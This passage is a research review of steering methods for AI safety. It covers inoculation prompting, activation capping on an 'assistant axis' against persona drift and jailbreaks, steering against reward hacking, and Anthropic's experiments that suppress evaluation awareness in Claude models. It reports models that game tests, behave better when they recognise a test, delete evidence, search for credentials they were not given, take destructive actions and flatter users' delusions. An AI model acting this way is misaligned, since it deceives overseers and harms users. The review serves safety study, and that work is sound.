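An inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the evil-assistant prompt. The model gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as one telling it to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

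In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the training data's format. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs, as long as they tested the model without a system prompt.

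Those nine models gave the name Hitler almost every time when the training prompt was restored. Some also gave it when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which suggests they were responding to familiar words more than to the instruction. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and the persona returned only under prompts very close to it.

The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the answers, repeating that prompt later caused GPT-4.1 to give misaligned responses to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written its own, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts no longer caused any misalignment. But using a model's own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in a related test. Including written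 reasoning in the training examples reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models. The problem should be smaller there because the models learn from their own answers and reasoning, but a test without the training prompt could still miss what remains.

Some newer versions of the method replace ordinary words with an invented token, since users are unlikely to type it by accident. Other prompts can still trigger the behavior, however. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a prompt with the token raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of questions, and an ordinary prompt mentioning a simulation raised it to 0.43. Telling the model that the token did not apply often triggered the behavior too.

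*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that its method contained cheating on tasks better, and no typed prompt brought much of the cheating back. The method failed on two other tasks. In one, the label was itself an instruction to be mean, so typing it made even some models without the training harass people.

Inoculation can also fail to take effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts meant to bring out bad advice or broad misalignment often did not, perhaps because the models refused to follow them. A prompt the model ignores can't make the bad examples less surprising. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better than the other wordings.

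Inoculating every example can weaken traits that the developer wants to keep. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore uses the inoculation prompt for only some training examples and ordinary prompts for the rest. Across six experiments, this preserved more of the wanted traits on average and suppressed more of the unwanted ones, particularly when the ordinary prompts were varied. With harmful financial advice, however, using a single ordinary prompt reduced the unwanted trait but also weakened the wanted one.

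## Keeping the assistant persona within its normal range

When OpenAI strengthened latents tied to the assistant's role, misaligned models behaved well again. A model can also leave that role without harmful fine-tuning, by slipping into another character during a conversation. Researchers call this persona drift. *The Assistant Axis*, which Christina Lu and four colleagues published in January 2026, measures drift along a single direction and tests an edit that strengthens the assistant persona only when it is unusually weak.

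### Finding the axis

Lu's team wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost. Three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) then answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model rated how fully each answer stayed in character, and the researchers averaged the activations of the answers that did, to get one vector per role. They also averaged the activations of the models' ordinary answers to the same questions. The assistant axis is a difference in means, computed at each layer:

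assistant axis = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

The same direction appeared when the researchers looked for the largest variation among the role vectors. In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from characters like bards and ghosts to ones like reviewers and consultants, and its cosine similarity with the assistant axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer. The default assistant was almost at one end of this direction, but closer to the middle on the next nine directions of variation.

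At least part of the axis seems to have existed before chat training. When the researchers added it to two base models, the models more often completed phrases like "My job is to" with the work of therapists or consultants, and less often with a religious purpose.

### What makes a model drift

Earlier research had mostly studied characters assigned in a system prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Lu's team instead asked whether models drift away from their default character. Another language model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long. The models stayed close to their usual reading on the assistant axis when helping with code and, mostly, with writing. The reading fell much further in therapy-like conversations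 and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models tested, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that answer moved from the previous one. Drift therefore depends mostly on what the user is currently asking, and it lasts as long as similar messages keep coming. Practical questions kept answers high on the axis. Answers fell lower when users disclosed distress, pressed the model about its inner experience or asked for a particular literary voice.

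To test whether drift matters for safety, the researchers gave Qwen a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. They paired each of 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions. First answers that measured further from the assistant persona tended to be followed by more harmful second answers, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across models. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

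### Raising only the low readings

If u is the assistant axis scaled to length 1 and τ is a threshold, the edit is

h' = h − min(h·u − τ, 0)u

If τ is 10, a reading of 7 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, so the edit adds 3 and raises the reading to 10. A reading of 14 gives min(4, 0) = 0, so the edit leaves it unchanged. Constant steering with a strength of 3 would also raise the first reading to 10, but it would raise the second to 17.

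The researchers call this activation capping, although it sets a minimum. They chose the 25th percentile of their sampled readings as the threshold, which was close to the default assistant's average reading. That is odd, because the axis is built so that the default assistant has a higher reading than the average role, and most of the sample came from other characters and traits.

A threshold near the assistant's average may also make the edit less selective than Anthropic's summary of the research suggests. If ordinary answers are spread evenly around their average, up to half of them would fall below the threshold and get a small push, though the summary describes an edit that leaves most behavior untouched.

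The edit helped only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once. One likely reason is that later layers can lower the reading again after a single-layer edit, much as they counteract other edits. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The capping experiments did not include Gemma.

### Harmful answers and abilities

The main safety test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without any edit, the three models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked without the jailbreak. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% according to *The Assistant Axis*, and by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Even a 60% reduction would leave the models giving harmful answers to about 26% to 35%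 of the jailbreak prompts.

The researchers found no overall loss from capping on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. They included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's social skills. Some settings raised scores slightly. But the researchers chose the best setting using these same tests, so it might do a little worse on new ones. Capping along the main line of variation among roles, instead of the assistant axis, reduced harmful answers less.

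### A conversation with and without the cap

In one test conversation, a simulated user talked to Qwen about whether AI is conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but its reading on the assistant axis fell as the user kept objecting that there had to be more to it. By the time the user mentioned that family members were worried, Qwen was assuring the user that they were not losing touch with reality. It then called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

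The researchers then replayed the same user messages with the cap on. Qwen was more measured about AI consciousness and didn't endorse the user's theories. In two other conversations, with simulated users in emotional distress, the uncapped models encouraged withdrawal from other people and missed or endorsed signs of suicidal thinking. The capped models stayed supportive and suggested contact with others.

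Replaying fixed messages keeps the comparison simple, but a real user would have reacted to the capped model's different answers. The examples are also few and selected, so they don't show how often the cap would help in such conversations.

### Capping compared with constant steering

Lu's team also added the axis at every token, at one middle layer. This significantly reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks, and the model usually answered a harmless version of the question instead of refusing. Steering in the opposite direction made models more willing to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but with this steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

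Anthropic says that capping worked about as well as constant steering against jailbreaks, and that constant steering risks hurting a model's abilities. But *The Assistant Axis* gives ability scores only for capping, so it doesn't show how large that risk is.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared the two kinds of edit directly, though for a different behavior. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests, which the model could pass only by reward hacking, that is, by satisfying the tests without doing what the developer intended. They computed one direction for reasoning that commits to cheating and another for reasoning that cites written rules against it. They either capped the cheating direction or subtracted it constantly. They strengthened the rules direction either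 with a floor, as Lu's team did with the assistant axis, or by adding it constantly. Each figure in the table comes from 60 attempts.

| Edit | Cheated on faulty tasks | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cheating direction capped at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cheating direction capped at −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Cheating direction subtracted, strength 4 | 2% | 70% |
| Cheating direction subtracted, strength 6 | 0% | 77% |
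| Rules direction raised to at least 16.5 | 10% | 73% |
| Rules direction added, strength 8 | 3% | 72% |
| Rules placed in the prompt | 2% | 77% |

Capping and constant subtraction worked about equally well, and neither clearly reduced the model's programming ability. With 60 attempts, the margin of error on the last column is about 9 points, so a small advantage for either could have gone unnoticed. Constant addition did at least as well as capping on both measures with directions found by gradient descent.

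The floor, the closest match to the edit on the assistant axis, did worse than constant addition. Lower floors did even worse, with cheating rates of 20% and 22%, so a higher floor might have matched constant addition. All these edits acted at a single layer, which suggests that editing several layers is necessary only for the assistant axis or for the models Lu's team used.

Meek and colleagues still see advantages in capping. Their model wrote about 80,000 tokens per attempt. If every edit risks a side effect, capping should be safer because it edits fewer tokens by smaller amounts. They also argue that the prompt is fragile, because one sentence in the user's message telling the model to disregard such rules undid most of the prompt's benefit. However, they didn't test the steered models against that sentence.

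### What a high reading leaves open

The assistant axis measures which character a model is playing, and a model playing the assistant can still give bad answers. When Lu's team steered Qwen toward the assistant and asked it about human trafficking, it treated the question as one about ordinary recruitment but still mentioned identifying vulnerable people. Llama, steered the same way, dropped the persona of a dishonest scientist but still explained how to design an experiment that would confirm a hypothesis. Reward hacking may be another example of bad behavior within the assistant persona, since it happens during programming, where the models in Lu's study stayed close to their usual persona.

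Users can also have good reasons to move a model out of the assistant persona. Requests for a distinctive literary voice lower the reading, so the cap would act on them even when they are harmless. None of the four ability tests measured fiction or role-play. In one encouraging example, a jailbreak told Qwen to be a broker of insider information. With the cap on, Qwen still took on the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. This example doesn't show whether a capped model can write a convincing villain. It is also unclear whether models trained with a bad persona projected out can do so.

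Finally, a single axis can't capture every change of character. In Qwen and Llama, the role vectors also differed along a line from collective characters, such as a swarm, to individual ones, such as a teenager. A model could move along that line with little change in its position on the assistant axis. Lu's team acknowledges that part of the persona may not be linear, or may be stored in the weights without showing up in activations.

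*ContextEcho* (2026) suggests that the original tests may have missed a form of drift. It tested 23 frontier models from 10 organizations in long programming sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, whereas Lu's programming conversations had stayed stable over at most 15 turns. The two results may not conflict, because *ContextEcho* scored the models' answers instead of reading their activations, and it had the models continue transcripts from another model, whose character they may have picked up. A single reminder of the assistant role largely restored the intended manner, and is much simpler than editing activations.

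Assigned characters can drift the other way, toward the model's default manner. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic or cold drifted this way over 100 turns. Capping the assistant axis would probably not help such a character last, and could make it fade sooner.

### Setting the threshold for new languages and tasks

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* closely replicated the axis for Qwen3-32B using only 30 roles and 50 questions. Its version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. Axes built in 30 other languages were less similar to the English one, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

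Constant steering toward the assistant persona cut harmful answers to a role-play jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9% across the nine languages tested. Deriving the axis from English rather than from the language of the conversation made a difference of only about two percentage points, even where the difference was statistically clear.

The threshold is a bigger problem than the direction. The model's average default reading was above the English threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and it tended to be lowest in those with the least text on the web. The English cap would therefore change ordinary answers most in the languages where the model has probably had the least training. The study measured these readings without applying the cap, so the effect on the answers is unknown.

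Meek and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved from programming to questions in ordinary language. The readings were distributed differently, and they used 91 of their 400 examples to choose new strengths and thresholds. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a comparable floor midway between the edges of the ranges of two samples, one of normal output and one of unwanted output. A developer could repeat this for each language or task, but would need examples of the unwanted behavior in each.

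Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia released a research demo that lets people chat with a capped and an uncapped model and watch their readings. Lu's team called using the cap in a commercial product an open problem. They had tested only open models, none of them frontier models, with no reasoning mode in use.

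## Audits of frontier models: features for being tested and for emotion

Most of the experiments so far used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, because outsiders can't edit the activations of a model whose weights are private. Evidence about stronger models comes mainly from the companies that build them. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each major model, and several cards since 2025 describe steering experiments. In these experiments, researchers change a model's activations to estimate how it would behave in circumstances that ordinary tests don't reproduce.

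### Why recognizing a test matters

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, models rarely act harmfully after writing that they are in a test. A test can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10% of the situations it treats as real and in none that it treats as tests. If it recognizes 80% of test scenarios, the tests will show a rate of 2%, compared with 10% in real use.

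Discarding every answer that mentions a test filters out test awareness only if the model always says when it suspects one. Anthropic had reason to think that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the final model with an earlier version from training. On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the latents whose activation rose most included those for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activation only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about a test couldn't have caused the rise there.

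They also amplified the difference between the new model and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, in the scores each gave to possible next tokens:

amplified logits = new logits + α(new logits − old logits)

With amplification at α = 1, the model mentioned tests more frequently, and often earlier in its answer. In one scenario, it called the situation a test when the ordinary model had not. The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user by offering a "reality check".

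### Subtracting signs of a test from Claude Sonnet 4.5

To test whether this recognition affected behavior, Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten were latents, including the four above and others for hypothetical situations and living in a simulation. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted each vector at every token and excluded answers that turned into gibberish.

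The table gives the results on three tests. The honeypots are invented scenarios in which the model could gain something by misbehaving, for example by deleting evidence against itself.

| Test | Mentioned a test, no edit | Misaligned actions, no edit | Misaligned actions, vector subtracted | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
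| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention tests less often, but most raised misaligned actions to no more than 5%. The 9% is the highest of 14 results on only 100 prompts, so chance may have inflated it. Ten random latents of the same length reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the chosen latents' effects. This control is less informative about the four vectors made from prompts, because they were not scaled to a standard length.

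In one honeypot, the model played an assistant that had leaked company material to students and could delete the files before an inspection. The unedited model refused to delete them, without mentioning a test. The researchers then subtracted the difference in activations between a prompt about testing and one about an ordinary conversation, and the edited model completed its routine tasks and deleted the files. The unedited model may therefore have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. But the edited model also didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves, so Anthropic acknowledges that the edit may just have impaired its reasoning.

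The same edits had a larger effect on the version from earlier in training, in some cases raising its rate of misaligned actions above Claude Sonnet 4's. Later training apparently improved the model's behavior in ways that didn't depend on recognizing tests.

Anthropic also ran automated audits, in which another AI model sets up a scenario and has a long exchange with the model being tested. Subtracting several of the vectors raised the score for concerning behavior, and the largest increases were well outside the range for random latents. The edited model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own. In one audit, it trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" while stating that this broke the rules. None of the edits made the model score worse than the unedited Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

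### Later Claude models

Some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training scenarios closely resembled the honeypots. Anthropic left such scenarios out of Claude Opus 4.5's training, hoping to make evaluation awareness matter less, and then repeated the steering experiments. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview report similar experiments. The table compares the results in automated audits.

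| Model | Effect on misaligned behavior | Random controls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rose with several vectors | Much smaller than the largest effects |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Rose modestly | Similar but weaker |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Rose moderately with one of four vectors | Substantially smaller |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Rose moderately with all three vectors | Modest or not significant |

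The rows don't form a clean trend because the vectors, scenarios and edits changed between models. In Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector a quarter as long as a typical activation at the middle layer, while in the two later models they edited every layer at a strength of about a tenth. They also used stricter controls for the later models, building them from pairs of neutral sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, so that they differed from the real vectors only in subject.

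In the two later models, cooperation with people trying to misuse the model changed most, and deception changed much less. Anthropic found no steered conversation with Claude Mythos Preview that scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. In Claude Opus 4.6, rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero. Anthropic reported that in separate tests of sycophancy and deception on Claude Opus 4.5, some of the vectors improved the model's behavior, and random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much as the real ones did.

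The edits also barely changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on practical biology questions. This comparison was partly a check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. If the models had been holding back because they recognized the test, removing that recognition should have raised their scores.

These results may understate the influence of evaluation awareness, because the edits only partly removed it. Anthropic checked this in Claude Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. On the blackmail test, subtraction nearly eliminated written mentions of being tested, but the oracle still found signs of awareness fairly often.

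According to the technology site allthings.how, suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and Anthropic had not fully explained this before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 again describes the effects on behavior as modest. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognizes tests. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests in writing significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, again with only modest effects on behavior so far.

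A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, and that belief doesn't always make it more careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes models that broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation, having discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which Anthropic attributes to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

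### Removing "tested" or adding "deployed"

Tim Hua and colleagues approached the problem differently in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (2025). In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua describes training models to act differently when someone is evaluating them. With such a model, unlike with Claude, researchers have a known difference between behavior in tests and in use, which they can use to check whether steering works.

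Anthropic built two of its vectors from this team's contrasting system prompts. In Claude Opus 4.6, both had much less effect than the vector made from a single pair of sentences, which described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and one "having a conversation with a user".

Neither approach shows whether it is better to remove "tested" or add "deployed", because subtracting a contrastive vector is the same edit as adding its reverse.

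*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered test awareness both up and down. A judge model labeled passages by whether the model under study appeared to recognize a test, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations there and used it to steer. But this only compares more test awareness with less. Comparing amplification of a desired feature with ablation of an undesired one would require one feature for tests and another for real use, and a separate edit to each. Anthropic's experiments with individual latents subtracted latents for fiction and fakery but did not strengthen any for real use.

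Subtracting a feature can push activations outside the range that occurs in real use. Capping the feature at levels measured in ordinary conversations would therefore come closer to showing how the model behaves when nothing suggests a test.

### Calm, desperation and destructive actions

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't imply that the model feels anything. According to *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by Stanford's Luo Lab, strengthening the representation of desperation led the model to cheat on a test. Anthropic suggests that strengthening the representation of calm could make models less likely to write "hacky" code.

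Experiments on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that calmer models can be less safe. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. It cut each session off just before that action and had the model continue under steering.

Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering with vectors for perfectionist, cautious and analytical personas. In sessions without steering, readings for positive emotions were also higher before a destructive action than before a pause to think.

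The two findings can both be right. A model may cheat in response to repeated failure, and calm could weaken that response. It may delete the wrong file because it acts without first reasoning about the action, which calm could make more likely. An engineer who strengthened calm to prevent one problem could therefore worsen the other. The findings may also differ because the experiments used different models.

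The published comparison for Claude Mythos Preview gives only the difference between the results of adding a vector and subtracting it, so the effect of each is unknown. If adding the vector raised destructive actions from 40% to 45% and subtracting it lowered them to 30%, the chart would show 15 points. It would show the same 15 points if adding the vector raised them to 55% and subtracting it had no effect.

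### Features that carry more than their labels

One latent in Claude Mythos Preview fired on unsafe and risky code. It was active in a session where the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Anthropic resampled that session with the latent subtracted and with it amplified, and both edits made the search less common. When the latent was subtracted, the model didn't consider the search and tried to finish the task by ordinary means. When it was amplified, the model often called the task unsafe and refused.

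In some other sessions, moderate amplification made the bad action more common before stronger amplification suppressed it. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. The ten emotion vectors closest to it all represented intense negative emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", although even these had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Amplifying an undesired feature can therefore suppress the associated behavior, as an engineer would expect ablation to do.

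The same doubt applies to the features for being tested. A vector might combine recognition of tests with a separate tendency to behave well, and subtracting it would then cause misbehavior whether or not the model thought it was being tested. Anthropic couldn't rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but considered it less likely because the prompts used to create the vectors don't mention good or bad behavior and the latents didn't appear to represent ethics.

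That defense is weaker for some vectors than for others. The latent for fake or suspicious content, one of the two with the broadest effects in the audits, also makes words like "fraud" more likely. Subtracting it could make the model less suspicious of a dishonest user, which would look like greater cooperation with misuse. The vector that contrasts testing with conversation may also make the model more agreeable.

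Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.6 may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. If so, the edit would disable a safeguard that also works with real users, and the steered model would behave worse than the ordinary model does in use.

One could check this by subtracting the same vectors during real work. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions with Claude Mythos Preview. If the vectors represent only awareness of being tested, subtracting them there should change very little. If the model became less careful, the vectors must also represent something else.
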